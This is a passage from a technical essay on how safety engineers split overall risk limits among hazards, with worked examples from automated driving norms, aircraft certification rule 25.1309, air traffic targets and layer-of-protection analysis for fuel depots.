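The car meets all three limits, and the limit on deaths is the tightest. More than half of the limit for light injuries is unused, but the manufacturer can use little of it, because every incident type that causes light injuries also causes worse ones. Slow pedestrian collisions could rise from 400 to 516 before severe injuries reached their limit. At that point the car would still cause only about 525 light injuries.

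Now suppose the developers find that they can't get fast pedestrian collisions below 25. These would cause 7.5 deaths, which leaves 2.5 for all other incidents, so their limit must fall from 200 to below 125. At 120 the total is 9.9 deaths and the car meets the norm again. Each additional fast pedestrian collision has to be offset by 15 fewer other incidents, because it is 15 times as likely to kill as one of them.

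In this exchange, deaths in fast pedestrian collisions rise from 5.4 to 7.5, and deaths in all other incidents fall from 4 to 2.4. If the other victims are mostly people in cars, the change makes driving safer and walking more dangerous. The inequality permits this because it limits only the sum. Warg and colleagues write that it would hardly be acceptable if all the permitted deaths were of children because collisions with children turned out to be harder to avoid. Ensuring fairness between road users therefore requires separate limits, in addition to those for each severity.

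### How far the contribution fractions can be trusted

Warg and colleagues call correct contribution fractions a vital part of the safety argument. They expect research and national accident databases to supply the data. In the worked example, the fractions have to be precise because the total is only 0.6 deaths below the limit. If 35 per cent of fast pedestrian collisions were fatal instead of 30 per cent, the total would be 10.3 deaths.

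Assuming that slow collisions cause no deaths is risky too. A pedestrian knocked over by a car at walking pace can die from the fall. If this happened in 1 of every 500 slow collisions, it would add 0.8 deaths and take the total to 10.2. The total stays within the budget only if at most 0.15 per cent of slow collisions are fatal. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true fraction is below that, an analyst would need records of about 2,000 slow collisions with no deaths.

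Accident databases also describe collisions involving cars driven by humans, which may happen at different speeds from those involving automated cars. If half of the fast pedestrian collisions happen at 20 km/h, where 2 per cent are fatal, and half at 60 km/h, where 58 per cent are fatal, the average is the 30 per cent in the table. An automated car might avoid more of the slower collisions, so that 60 per cent of those that remain happen at 60 km/h, which raises the fatal fraction to 35.6 per cent. With 18 collisions, as before, the car would meet its safety goal for this incident type, but total deaths would be 10.4, which is over the limit.

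Warg and colleagues rejected exposure as an input because it depends on how the car drives. Contribution fractions have the same weakness when an incident type covers a wide range of speeds.

Narrower types reduce the problem. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) divides pedestrian collisions into five speed bands. It sets a minimum average time between collisions in each band, based on Swedish injury data and an estimate of hours driven. The right-hand column converts these figures to the unit of the worked example.

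| Impact speed | Minimum average time between collisions | Collisions permitted in 10⁹ hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 10,000 |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1,000 |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours | 100 |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours | 10 |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 |

This table uses impact speed as a proxy for severity, so it has no contribution fractions. Without them, nobody can tell how many deaths the table permits. If 1 in 1,000 collisions below 10 km/h were fatal, collisions in that band alone could cause 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours, which is the whole limit in the worked example. Narrow bands also require more evidence, because the frequency for each band has to be proved separately.

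### Whether the list of incident types is complete

The main advantage Warg and colleagues claim for the norm is completeness. Engineers can never be sure they have thought of every hazard, but they can define incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to one of them. This takes some care. The three types for vulnerable road users, for instance, do not include a collision at 80 km/h, which a fault could cause even in a car that should never drive that fast.

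An incident type called "other" closes all such gaps. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren include one in their list of loss events, their term for accidents and near-accidents, in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (2025). They argue that this is possible because loss categories, unlike hazards, do not depend on how engineers build the car.

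The claim is correct, but completeness in this sense is easy to achieve. A list with only two entries, "collisions with pedestrians" and "everything else", is also complete. The "other" type is useful only if it has a share, contribution fractions and evidence that the car will keep to the share. All three are hard to obtain for events that nobody has described.

Suppose the manufacturer in the worked example adds a type for unforeseen incidents and gives it the remaining 0.6 deaths per 10⁹ hours. The manufacturer cannot learn from any database what fraction of these incidents will be fatal. A cautious engineer would assume that all of them are and permit at most 0.6 incidents in 10⁹ hours, or one every 1.7 billion hours. An engineer who assumed that 2 per cent are fatal, as with the other incidents, would permit 30 in 10⁹ hours, 50 times as many.

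*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) follows ISO 21448 in separating known from unknown scenarios. For unknown scenarios, the manufacturer must establish enough confidence that the remaining risk will not violate any acceptance criterion. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest looking for rare events in crash statistics and modelling how often they occur. They accept that some risk remains because some rare events have yet to happen, but they expect the approach to bound it well. That seems optimistic for accidents peculiar to automated cars, such as a whole fleet stopping in traffic after a faulty update, because statistics on human drivers contain nothing similar.

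Even with a complete list of incidents, engineers still have to find out what could cause slow pedestrian collisions, for example, before they can show that these will stay below their share. Warg and colleagues accept this. Their method moves the analysis of scenarios from setting goals to designing the car, where most of the complexity remains.

BMW's framework shows what such an analysis involves. Werling and colleagues start from hazard scenarios and say that no method they know of can claim to find them all. To keep the number manageable, they first describe each scenario only by what affects the consequences. Rain, for example, makes late braking more likely but does not change what happens in a given collision, so they leave it for a later stage. They then work backwards from an injury budget for each scenario. For sudden events, such as a slower car cutting in, the rate of injury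 is

(rate of the scenario) × (probability that the system reacts wrongly) × (probability of a collision) × (probability of injury).

Say that cars cut in once every 10 hours, a wrong reaction leads to a collision half of the time, and 1 in 100 of these collisions causes a severe injury. If the scenario's budget is 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, the system may react wrongly at most

10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁵

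of the time, or once in 50,000 cut-ins. The figures are invented. Werling and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of a scenario from sources such as data on customers' cars. Here the objection about exposure returns, because a car that leaves longer gaps than human drivers do may invite more cut-ins.

The two methods can be combined by dividing an incident type's share among scenarios. If engineers overlook a scenario, it has no share in a list of scenarios and nobody monitors it, whereas with a list of incident types, any collision it causes still counts against an existing share. If there are enough of these collisions, the manufacturer will notice that the share is used up. This helps only once the cars are on the road. Before launch, a risk estimate built from known scenarios will be too low under either method.

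### Incidents that involve several people

The sum in the norm counts each incident under exactly one type, but a real accident can involve more than one, as when a car hits a cyclist and then a pedestrian. Warg and colleagues suspect that engineers can treat such an accident as several two-party incidents, here one with the cyclist and one with the pedestrian. This keeps the average number of injuries correct if the engineers also know how often the collisions happen together and how severe they are when they do. For example, a pedestrian thrown by a car into the path of a lorry is more likely to die than the contribution fraction for a simple collision implies.

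Engineers must also decide whether they are counting fatal accidents or deaths. The worked example assumed one victim per incident. If a fatal accident in the "all others" row killed 1.3 people on average, deaths in that row would rise from 4 to 5.2, bringing the total to 10.6. That would exceed a limit of 10 deaths, although the number of fatal accidents would still be within a limit of 10.

Induced incidents, in which the automated car contributes to an accident without being part of the collision, are harder still. For example, the car might brake sharply for a plastic bag, causing the driver behind to swerve and hit a cyclist. Warg and colleagues include such incidents in their classification but admit that they may be difficult to define clearly. They can also be difficult to count, since the car may drive on without recording anything. If two automated cars from different makers both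 contributed, each maker could count the whole accident, half of it or none of it. An "other" type doesn't solve this, because someone must still decide whether the event belongs in the manufacturer's budget at all.

### Using the limits while the car drives

Gyllenhammar's (2025) doctoral thesis at KTH, *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, connects the norm to the decisions a car makes on the road. It extends precautionary safety, the idea that a car should adapt to what might happen, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, as well as to what its sensors currently detect.

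Krook and colleagues explain a simple version, which Rodrigues de Campos and two co-authors published in 2021. Engineers first estimate how often pedestrians appear in front of the car on a given type of road. They then simulate the car's emergency braking to find out how often it would still hit the pedestrian, and at what speed. In the example, pedestrians appear once in 10,000 hours on urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h. If the car is driving at 60 km/h, 5 per cent of these encounters end in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h. The average time between such impacts is

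10,000 hours / 0.05 = 200,000 hours.

The norm for this band requires at least 1 million hours, so the car may not drive at 60 km/h on these roads. Before it could drive at 70 km/h, its developers would have to reduce the probability of such an impact at that speed to 1 per cent.

This calculation applies the norm to each type of road separately, which is stricter than applying it to the average over all roads. Suppose the car spends a tenth of its time on these urban roads and the rest on motorways, where pedestrians appear about once in 10 million hours. If it drove at 60 km/h on the urban roads, it would average one impact at 10 to 20 km/h in about 2 million hours overall, which is within the norm. The low risk on motorways would offset the extra danger to people who live near the urban roads. Gyllenhammar and colleagues write in their safety argument that meeting the norm statistically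 refers mainly to the whole fleet, but that manufacturers can add limits for specific situations.

A later thesis, *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), makes the calculation more realistic. It considers cases in which the car's perception fails. Its method gives the car an estimate of its ability to avoid each kind of accident and allows for uncertainty in the probabilities, so the car can check its decisions against the norm even when data are scarce.

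In July 2026, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues published a more general form of the approach in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, which describes how a car can adjust its driving to stay within limits on accidents, injuries and deaths together. They tested it in a simulation in which a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle follows the car. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but makes the other vehicle more likely to hit the car.

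*A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, a poster by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues on the same case, shows that the highest speed at which the car meets the norm depends on how hard it will brake. With nobody behind, the car may brake harder and so avoid pedestrians more effectively. Basic physics shows roughly how large the effect is. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop. If a vehicle close behind limits braking to 5 m/s², the car must drive at about 40 km/h to stop in the same distance.

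The simulation also showed that setting limits for several levels of injury helps. To see why, suppose, in an invented example, that a pedestrian steps out 1,000 times in front of a car with another vehicle close behind. Half of the collisions with the pedestrian cause light injuries, 40 per cent cause severe injuries and 10 per cent cause death. Half of the rear-end collisions cause light injuries, 1 per cent cause severe injuries and none cause death.

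| Outcome of 1,000 encounters | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the pedestrian | 40 | 10 |
| Rear-end collisions | 20 | 200 |
| All collisions | 60 | 210 |
| Light injuries | 30 | 105 |
| Severe injuries | 16.2 | 6 |
| Deaths | 4 | 1 |

A car with a single limit on the number of collisions would brake gently and kill four times as many people. If the limit were on deaths instead, the car would brake hard, even though this causes more light injuries. With a limit for each severity, both ways of braking may be unacceptable at the car's current speed, in which case it would slow down before anyone steps out.

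All this depends on the car having accurate estimates of how often people step into the road, how well its sensors work and how its brakes will perform. Gyllenhammar and colleagues point out that engineers can measure how often events occur in traffic before the car is finished. That is reasonable for animals on the road, but pedestrians may step out more often once they learn that automated cars always stop for them.

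Estimates of the car's abilities are a bigger gap. The open research problems in the safety argument, which divides the claim that the car is acceptably safe into a chain of smaller goals, include reliably estimating what the sensors, the perception system and the vehicle can do. A car that overestimates how well it can perceive its surroundings will calculate that a dangerous speed is within the norm, and every car with the same software will make the same mistake. It is also unclear whether the method will work for every kind of accident at once, and whether a car can do the calculations quickly enough without a simplified model.

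## Equal shares for a counted list of hazards: aviation

Aircraft engineers count the hazards and give each an equal share of the risk budget, which is a simpler rule than the one proposed for automated cars. It produced the limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for any system failure that could destroy an airliner.

The limit belongs to rule 25.1309, which covers the systems of large aircraft and has closely matched American and European versions. The rule applies to failure conditions, aviation's term for hazards caused by failures or errors. Engineers define a failure condition, such as the loss of all airspeed displays, by its effect on the aircraft and on people, regardless of which component caused it.

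### Where one in a billion comes from

Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the figure to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, which gave a total for all such hazards of

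10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

To check an aircraft against this total, someone would have had to analyse every system numerically and add up the results. The regulators considered that impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives the same derivation in its current guidance, part of *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary.

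A fixed share is practical because the team that designs the brakes can check its own work without knowing what the supplier of the flight computers has achieved, and nobody has to negotiate over shares. But it also means that nobody has to add the shares up. The FAA now states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals or expectations, so the American guidance includes the total of 10⁻⁷ only as historical background.

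### The severity classes

Less severe failure conditions have higher limits, which rise by a factor of 100 from each class to the next.

| Class | Typical effects | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
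| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

These limits are approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and up to twice the limit for major ones. It does not require a numerical analysis of minor conditions.

The derivation sets a total only for the catastrophic class. If an aircraft had 100 hazardous conditions, each at its limit and each killing one person, they would cause

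100 × 10⁻⁷ × 1 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per flight hour.

If a hundred catastrophic failure conditions each occurred at the maximum allowed rate and killed 150 people each time, they would cause an expected 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per flight hour. Accidents in the class with few deaths per accident could therefore kill almost as many people in total as accidents in the class for crashes.

The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic conditions is also uncertain. The FAA treats two or more deaths as "multiple", but it does not define the "small number" of deaths that a hazardous condition may cause. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised 25.1309, the agency had planned to define it as one death, but manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA rejected that too, and still lets manufacturers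 decide based on the size of the aircraft, the number of people aboard and the fleet size. Their decision can change the probability limit by a factor of 100.

### What the 2024 rule changed

The 2024 rule left the numerical values unchanged and in the guidance. It added definitions of the severity classes and of probability terms such as "extremely improbable" to the regulation, along with the hazardous class, which Europe already had. The rule also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe. This had long been the FAA's position.

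The main new requirement concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose a backup system is silently out of order for 1 in every 100,000 flight hours, and the main system fails once in 10,000 hours. The average frequency of losing both is

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

which is within the limit. On an aircraft whose backup has already failed, however, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per hour, or 100,000 times the limit. The average hides this because so few aircraft are in that state at any moment.

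When two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, manufacturers must now show that further protection against faults is impractical, that the remaining risk once the latent failure has happened is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that the combined probability of the latent failures does not exceed 1 in 1,000. The design in the example fails the second requirement. A design that only just met the last two would have an average risk of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition, so the limit on the average is still necessary. EASA adopted these requirements in 2020, and the FAA revised its proposal to match them more closely after manufacturers complained about having to meet two standards.

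### If there are more than a hundred

The limit of 10⁻⁹ keeps the total within 10⁻⁷ only if the count of a hundred catastrophic conditions is right. The next table shows the total for 100 and 300 such conditions, with every condition at the limit or at three times the limit, which is the most the FAA would normally accept.

| Catastrophic conditions | Frequency of each | Total per flight hour | Accidents in 100 million hours |
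|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 |
| 300 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 |
| 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 90 |

In the last row, system failures alone cause almost as many accidents as the British regulators had attributed to all causes. The FAA writes that it began to assign probabilities to system failures so that the spread of safety-critical systems would not make catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed limit per condition cannot prevent that increase, because each condition that a new system adds raises the permitted total.

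The FAA calls a failure condition extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of one type. A type with 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 300 million hours, so a condition at the limit would happen 0.3 times on average. With a hundred such conditions, the expected number of accidents is 30. The FAA's wording can obscure this total because it is reasonable not to expect any particular condition to occur, even though some almost certainly will.

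For a small aircraft, the error may instead make the total stricter than intended. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If such an aircraft had only 20 catastrophic conditions, its total would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, five times stricter than the airliner's. There may be good reasons to be stricter over a city, but the derivation doesn't include them.

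The count also depends on how engineers draw up the list. A failure condition is defined by its effect, so two faulty valves that lead to the same loss of control count as one condition and get one share. But the definition also takes account of the phase of flight, so brake failure on take-off and brake failure on landing could be two conditions, each with its own share.

The FAA does close a related loophole. A failure that matters only during landing could have a probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing and still average 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on a ten-hour flight. For such failures, the FAA applies the limit to each flight, so the probability must be about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight, however long the flight lasts.

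### What equal shares leave out

Equal shares take no account of what each reduction costs, which process engineers do consider when they decide how far to reduce a risk. Imagine two designs with ten catastrophic conditions each. In design A, all ten are at 10⁻⁹. In design B, nine are at 10⁻¹⁰ and the tenth, which would be very expensive to reduce, is at 5 × 10⁻⁹. The totals are

design A: 10 × 10⁻⁹ = 10 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

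design B: 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Design B is safer overall, but only design A meets the limit for every condition. A manufacturer with design B would have to spend heavily on the tenth condition and would get no credit for the other nine. Pooling the shares would solve this, but it would require the central accounting that the British regulators wanted to avoid.

Some hazards have no numerical share of the risk budget. The FAA exempts jammed flight controls from the probability limits because calculating their probability is impractical, and covers them under a separate rule. EASA exempts them only from the ban on single failures. Separate rules also cover certain brake failures and engines that throw out broken parts. Neither agency counts sabotage among the hazards.

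Software mistakes have no share either. The FAA distinguishes failures, in which a part stops working as intended, from errors, such as a wrong requirement or a programming mistake. For complex systems, engineers control errors through development assurance, a process of specifying, checking and testing that is more rigorous when the possible consequences are more severe. This is sensible because nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a mistake in a specification, but it means that even a correct sum of the calculated probabilities would be lower than the true risk.

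### The accident record

Defenders of the limit can reply that the sum in the table is unrealistic because most conditions are far below their limits. An aircraft that can survive any single failure often has enough redundancy to make a catastrophe much rarer than the rule demands. If 30 of 300 conditions were at 10⁻⁹ and the other 270 at a hundredth of that, the total would be

30 × 10⁻⁹ + 270 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

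about a third of the original budget.

Accident data are consistent with this reply. If a flight lasts two hours on average, Junietz and colleagues' figure of about one fatal accident in 10 million flights comes to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for all causes. Even if system failures had caused all of these accidents, the rate would be half the 10⁻⁷ that the British regulators allowed for systems. If system failures still cause a tenth of them, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹, a twentieth of the budget.

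The FAA uses the same kind of evidence to explain why the values have not changed since Concorde, saying that experience in service shows the resulting safety is acceptable. That is a good reason to keep the rules as a whole, but weak evidence for the number itself. Airliners also became safer through better pilot training, the ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and the lessons of earlier crashes. The service record doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the number rather than these other causes, and no test programme could directly confirm a frequency of 10⁻⁹.

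An average over all airliners can also hide a dangerous aircraft type. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor led a flight control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The type had made fewer than a million flights by then, so its fatal accident rate was more than 20 times the average above.

Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond correctly within seconds. A major condition is allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing had not applied the 10⁻⁹ limit to this condition, so the crashes provide little evidence about whether that limit is strict enough. They show how important it is to classify severity correctly before assigning a share.

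That classification still relies on assumptions about pilots. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the crew can recognise a failure and the necessary action does not overload them, the analysis may assume that they act correctly. This can leave out substantial risk. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 hours and kills everyone aboard if the pilots respond wrongly. If they respond wrongly 1 time in 100, this failure alone would cause crashes at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the entire budget for systems. The 2024 guidance also follows Congress's 2020 instruction, issued after the crashes, to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

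### Dividing collision risk by direction

Air traffic management has its own budget for collisions between aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, calls the limit a target level of safety. For aircraft en route, the usual target is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each direction in which controllers keep aircraft apart: sideways, along the route and vertically. The total is

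3 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

A collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents, so each share permits one collision in 400 million flight hours.

These shares are also equal, but the count is much more reliable than the hundred failure conditions because the number of spatial directions is fixed at three. ICAO divided the vertical share again when it reduced the vertical separation between aircraft at high altitude from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. It allotted at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to technical errors in holding altitude, such as those of a faulty altimeter, and the rest to operational errors, such as a pilot climbing to the wrong level.

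The shares are less independent than the division implies. Two aircraft assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart collide only if they lose that separation while one is directly above the other. When navigation was imprecise, aircraft were usually some distance to either side of a route's centre line, which gave some protection against altitude errors. Satellite navigation keeps them much closer to the line. If the sideways spread shrinks to a tenth, the chance that one aircraft is directly above the other rises about tenfold, and so does the risk from altitude errors, even though the altimeters are no less accurate. Pilots over the oceans are therefore allowed to fly slightly to the right of their assigned track.

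### Dividing by severity and number of hazards

A target for collisions is little help to an engineer designing, say, a new radar display. European air traffic organisations therefore also limit less serious events. *Risk Classification Scheme*, a European guidance document, defines a risk classification scheme as a set of maximum frequencies, one for each severity class, per flight hour or another unit of exposure.

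One earlier European scheme borrowed the factor of 100 between classes from aircraft certification. It allowed accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour and major incidents, two classes lower, at 10⁻⁴. Analysts who used it to assess text messages between controllers and pilots assumed that 100 hazards could lead to a major incident, so each hazard received

10⁻⁴ / 100 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

The same round number thus turned up again for a different list of hazards.

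SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, uses a more refined version in which each type of accident, such as a mid-air collision or a collision on a runway, has its own severity classes. For mid-air collisions, the classes run from a conflict between flight plans that someone resolves early, through a loss of separation, to the collision itself. Severity here reflects how many safety barriers have failed, so the lower classes contain precursor events, which are less serious events that usually happen before a serious one.

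SESAR then divides the maximum frequency of a class, F, by the number of hazards that can lead to it, N, and by an impact factor, IM:

limit for one hazard = F / (N × IM).

The impact factor lowers the limit for hazards that affect more aircraft than usual. Suppose that F is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour and N is 25. A hazard that endangers one pair of aircraft has an impact factor of 1, so its limit is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. If the failure of a radar display endangers ten pairs at once, its impact factor is 10 and its limit is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. At these limits, both hazards cause the same number of dangerous situations, which is fairer than giving them the same frequency. The limits still depend on counting the hazards correctly, as they do in aircraft certification.

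*Functional Hazard Assessment*, another part of the European guidance, recommends assessing the combined risk as well, but only if the method for setting the limits has no explicit link to an acceptable total. Exempting methods that have such a link is lenient, because the number of hazards can still grow.

Like the hourly limits for cars, a limit per flight hour permits more accidents as traffic grows. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment* describes a scheme that several air traffic control providers developed together from worldwide accident data for 2000 to 2009. The scheme includes a factor of 1.16 for the traffic growth expected between 2007 and 2018. To keep the yearly number of accidents constant despite that growth, the providers would have to lower the limit by about 14 per cent.

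Limits on precursor events also depend on how often those events turn into accidents. Under the earlier scheme, if major incidents occur at their limit of 10⁻⁴, at most 1 in 10,000 may end in an accident to keep accidents within their limit of 10⁻⁸. If the true fraction were 1 in 1,000, air traffic control could keep every hazard within its share and still have ten times the permitted number of accidents. The fraction could rise that high if one fault disabled several barriers together, for example by removing an aircraft from both the controller's screen and the conflict warning system.

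## Limits for single scenarios and the cost of reducing them: process plants

No two chemical plants have the same hazards, so process engineers can't divide a total risk budget by an industry-wide count, as aircraft engineers do with their hundred failure conditions. They usually compare each accident scenario's frequency with a limit for that scenario. A popular method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published a book on it in 2001.

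*Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (Process Improvement Institute, 2026), from the method's originators, describes LOPA as only one option. The team that reviews a plant's hazards can judge most scenarios without numbers, often very well, but its judgement depends on its members' experience. LOPA makes the decisions more consistent.

### How LOPA works

A scenario starts with an initiating event, such as a stuck gauge. An accident follows only if every safeguard fails and the circumstances are unfavourable. LOPA therefore multiplies

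(frequency of the initiating event) × (probability that each safeguard fails) × (probability of each necessary circumstance).

The circumstances, which engineers call conditional modifiers, include the weather, a source of ignition and the presence of people. The analyst compares the result with a target for accidents of that severity. If the result exceeds the target, the gap determines how reliable an additional safeguard would have to be.

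Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that industry, unions and regulators published in 2009, sets three conditions for a safeguard. The safeguard must be able to prevent the accident on its own, it must be independent of the other safeguards and of the initiating event, and the company must be able to check that it still works. An alarm alone does not count, because somebody has to respond to it and a valve has to close.

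The guidance followed a 2005 explosion at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. About 300 tonnes of petrol had overflowed from a tank, and the vapour exploded. Nobody died, mainly because the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning, according to *Learning the Lessons From Buncefield*.

### A worked case: an overfilled petrol tank

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 system reduces the frequency of an accident by a factor of 10 to 100, a SIL 2 system by 100 to 1,000 and a SIL 3 system by 1,000 to 10,000.

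Suppose ten people work at night within 250 metres of a petrol tank. The Buncefield guidance assumes that an explosion would kill everyone within that distance who is not in a specially protected building. For an accident that kills ten people at an existing site, Stanley and colleagues propose a target of 10⁻⁵ per year. They divide HSE's upper limit for such accidents by ten, then divide by ten again to allow for other scenarios.

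The tank can overflow because the control system fails or because the operator forgets to stop the transfer. Under the standard, a company cannot claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system, even if its records show fewer. That limit comes to about 0.09 failures a year, which the table rounds up to 0.1. The operator makes 100 transfers a year and forgets to stop 1 in 1,000 of them, which also gives 0.1 failures a year. Apart from the limit on the control system, these figures and the probabilities in the table are invented.

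| | Control system fails | Operator forgets to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alarm and response fail | 0.1 | 1 |
| Air is still enough for a large cloud to form | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cloud ignites | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Explosions per year | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ |

The alarm gets credit in the first column because it is independent of the control system, but none in the second because it relies on the operator who has just made the mistake. The guidance tentatively assumes that a large cloud in still air always explodes if it ignites, so the table has no row for the probability of explosion after ignition.

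The guidance requires the analyst to add up the frequencies of all the causes. The sum is 5.5 × 10⁻³ per year, or 550 times the target, so the depot needs a SIL 2 automatic shutdown that fails at most once in 550 demands. The shutdown must also have its own sensor and valve. If the control system were the only cause, the frequency would be 50 times the target, and a SIL 1 shutdown that failed at most once in 50 demands would be enough.

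Conditional modifiers need as much care as safeguards. Still air is most common at night, so the analyst should use the number of people on site at night, not the daily average. If operators go out to investigate a suspected leak, people are more likely to be near the tank during an overflow than on an ordinary night.

### Passing every test and exceeding the total

The Buncefield guidance also includes a risk matrix, a table that rates a scenario by its frequency and the number of people it would kill. A scenario with 2 to 10 deaths counts as broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ per year. Suppose a depot has 20 tanks and each has a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁷. Every tank passes, but the frequency for the depot is

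20 × 9 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

The same matrix would rate a single scenario of that frequency as tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For sites with ten or more tanks, the guidance warns that the combined risk may need a separate assessment. HSE reviewed early LOPA studies of tank overflows and found that some had applied a target for all hazards to a single event, and some had shared targets between tanks incorrectly.

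An analyst can also meet a single-scenario limit by splitting the scenario. The petrol tank needs a shutdown that reduces the frequency of explosions by a factor of 550. If the analyst divides the overflow into six equally frequent scenarios, for example by cause and supply line, each has a frequency of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Each needs a reduction by a factor of only about 92, so a SIL 1 system appears to be enough. With that system, the tank's total explosion frequency would be 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, six times the target.

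The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* calls this "accident splitting". It notes that there is no single correct level of detail for a list of safety issues, so splitting need not be dishonest. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which recommends risk matrices to AI developers, describes the same effect and warns that two risks in the lowest category do not necessarily add up to one risk in the next category up.

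Matrices can also rank scenarios wrongly. Take two scenarios under the Buncefield matrix:

| Deaths | Frequency per year | Average deaths per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Broadly acceptable |

The second scenario causes four times as many deaths on average but gets the more favourable rating. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. When the more severe hazards are rarer, as is common in process plants, a matrix can do worse than random ranking. A company that divides a budget by these ratings may therefore spend its money on the smaller risk.

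### Dividing the total, keeping a reserve or adding up

The oldest remedy is to allow each hazard only a small fraction of the total risk. In the early 1970s, Trevor Kletz of the British company ICI proposed that no single risk to an employee should exceed about a tenth of the chemical industry's death rate. That rate was about 3.5 deaths per 100 million hours worked, so the limit for each risk was roughly 0.4.

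Gibson's *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety* describes how a division of ICI developed the rule. Chemicals and processes had caused only about half of the company's fatal accidents, and the rest were from causes such as falls. The division therefore set a limit of 2 deaths per 100 million hours for all process risks together. If engineers had not identified all of these risks, the limit for each was 0.4. Five risks at 0.4 add up to the limit of 2, so the rule works only if a worker faces no more than about five large ones.

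Bulloch, in *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk Criteria for Chemical Processes*, applied the company's approach to a hypothetical chlorine reactor that would detonate about once in 14 years. Four operators take turns to run it, and the one on shift spends a sixth of the time nearby. One in 20 detonations would kill an operator who was there. Each operator's risk of death is

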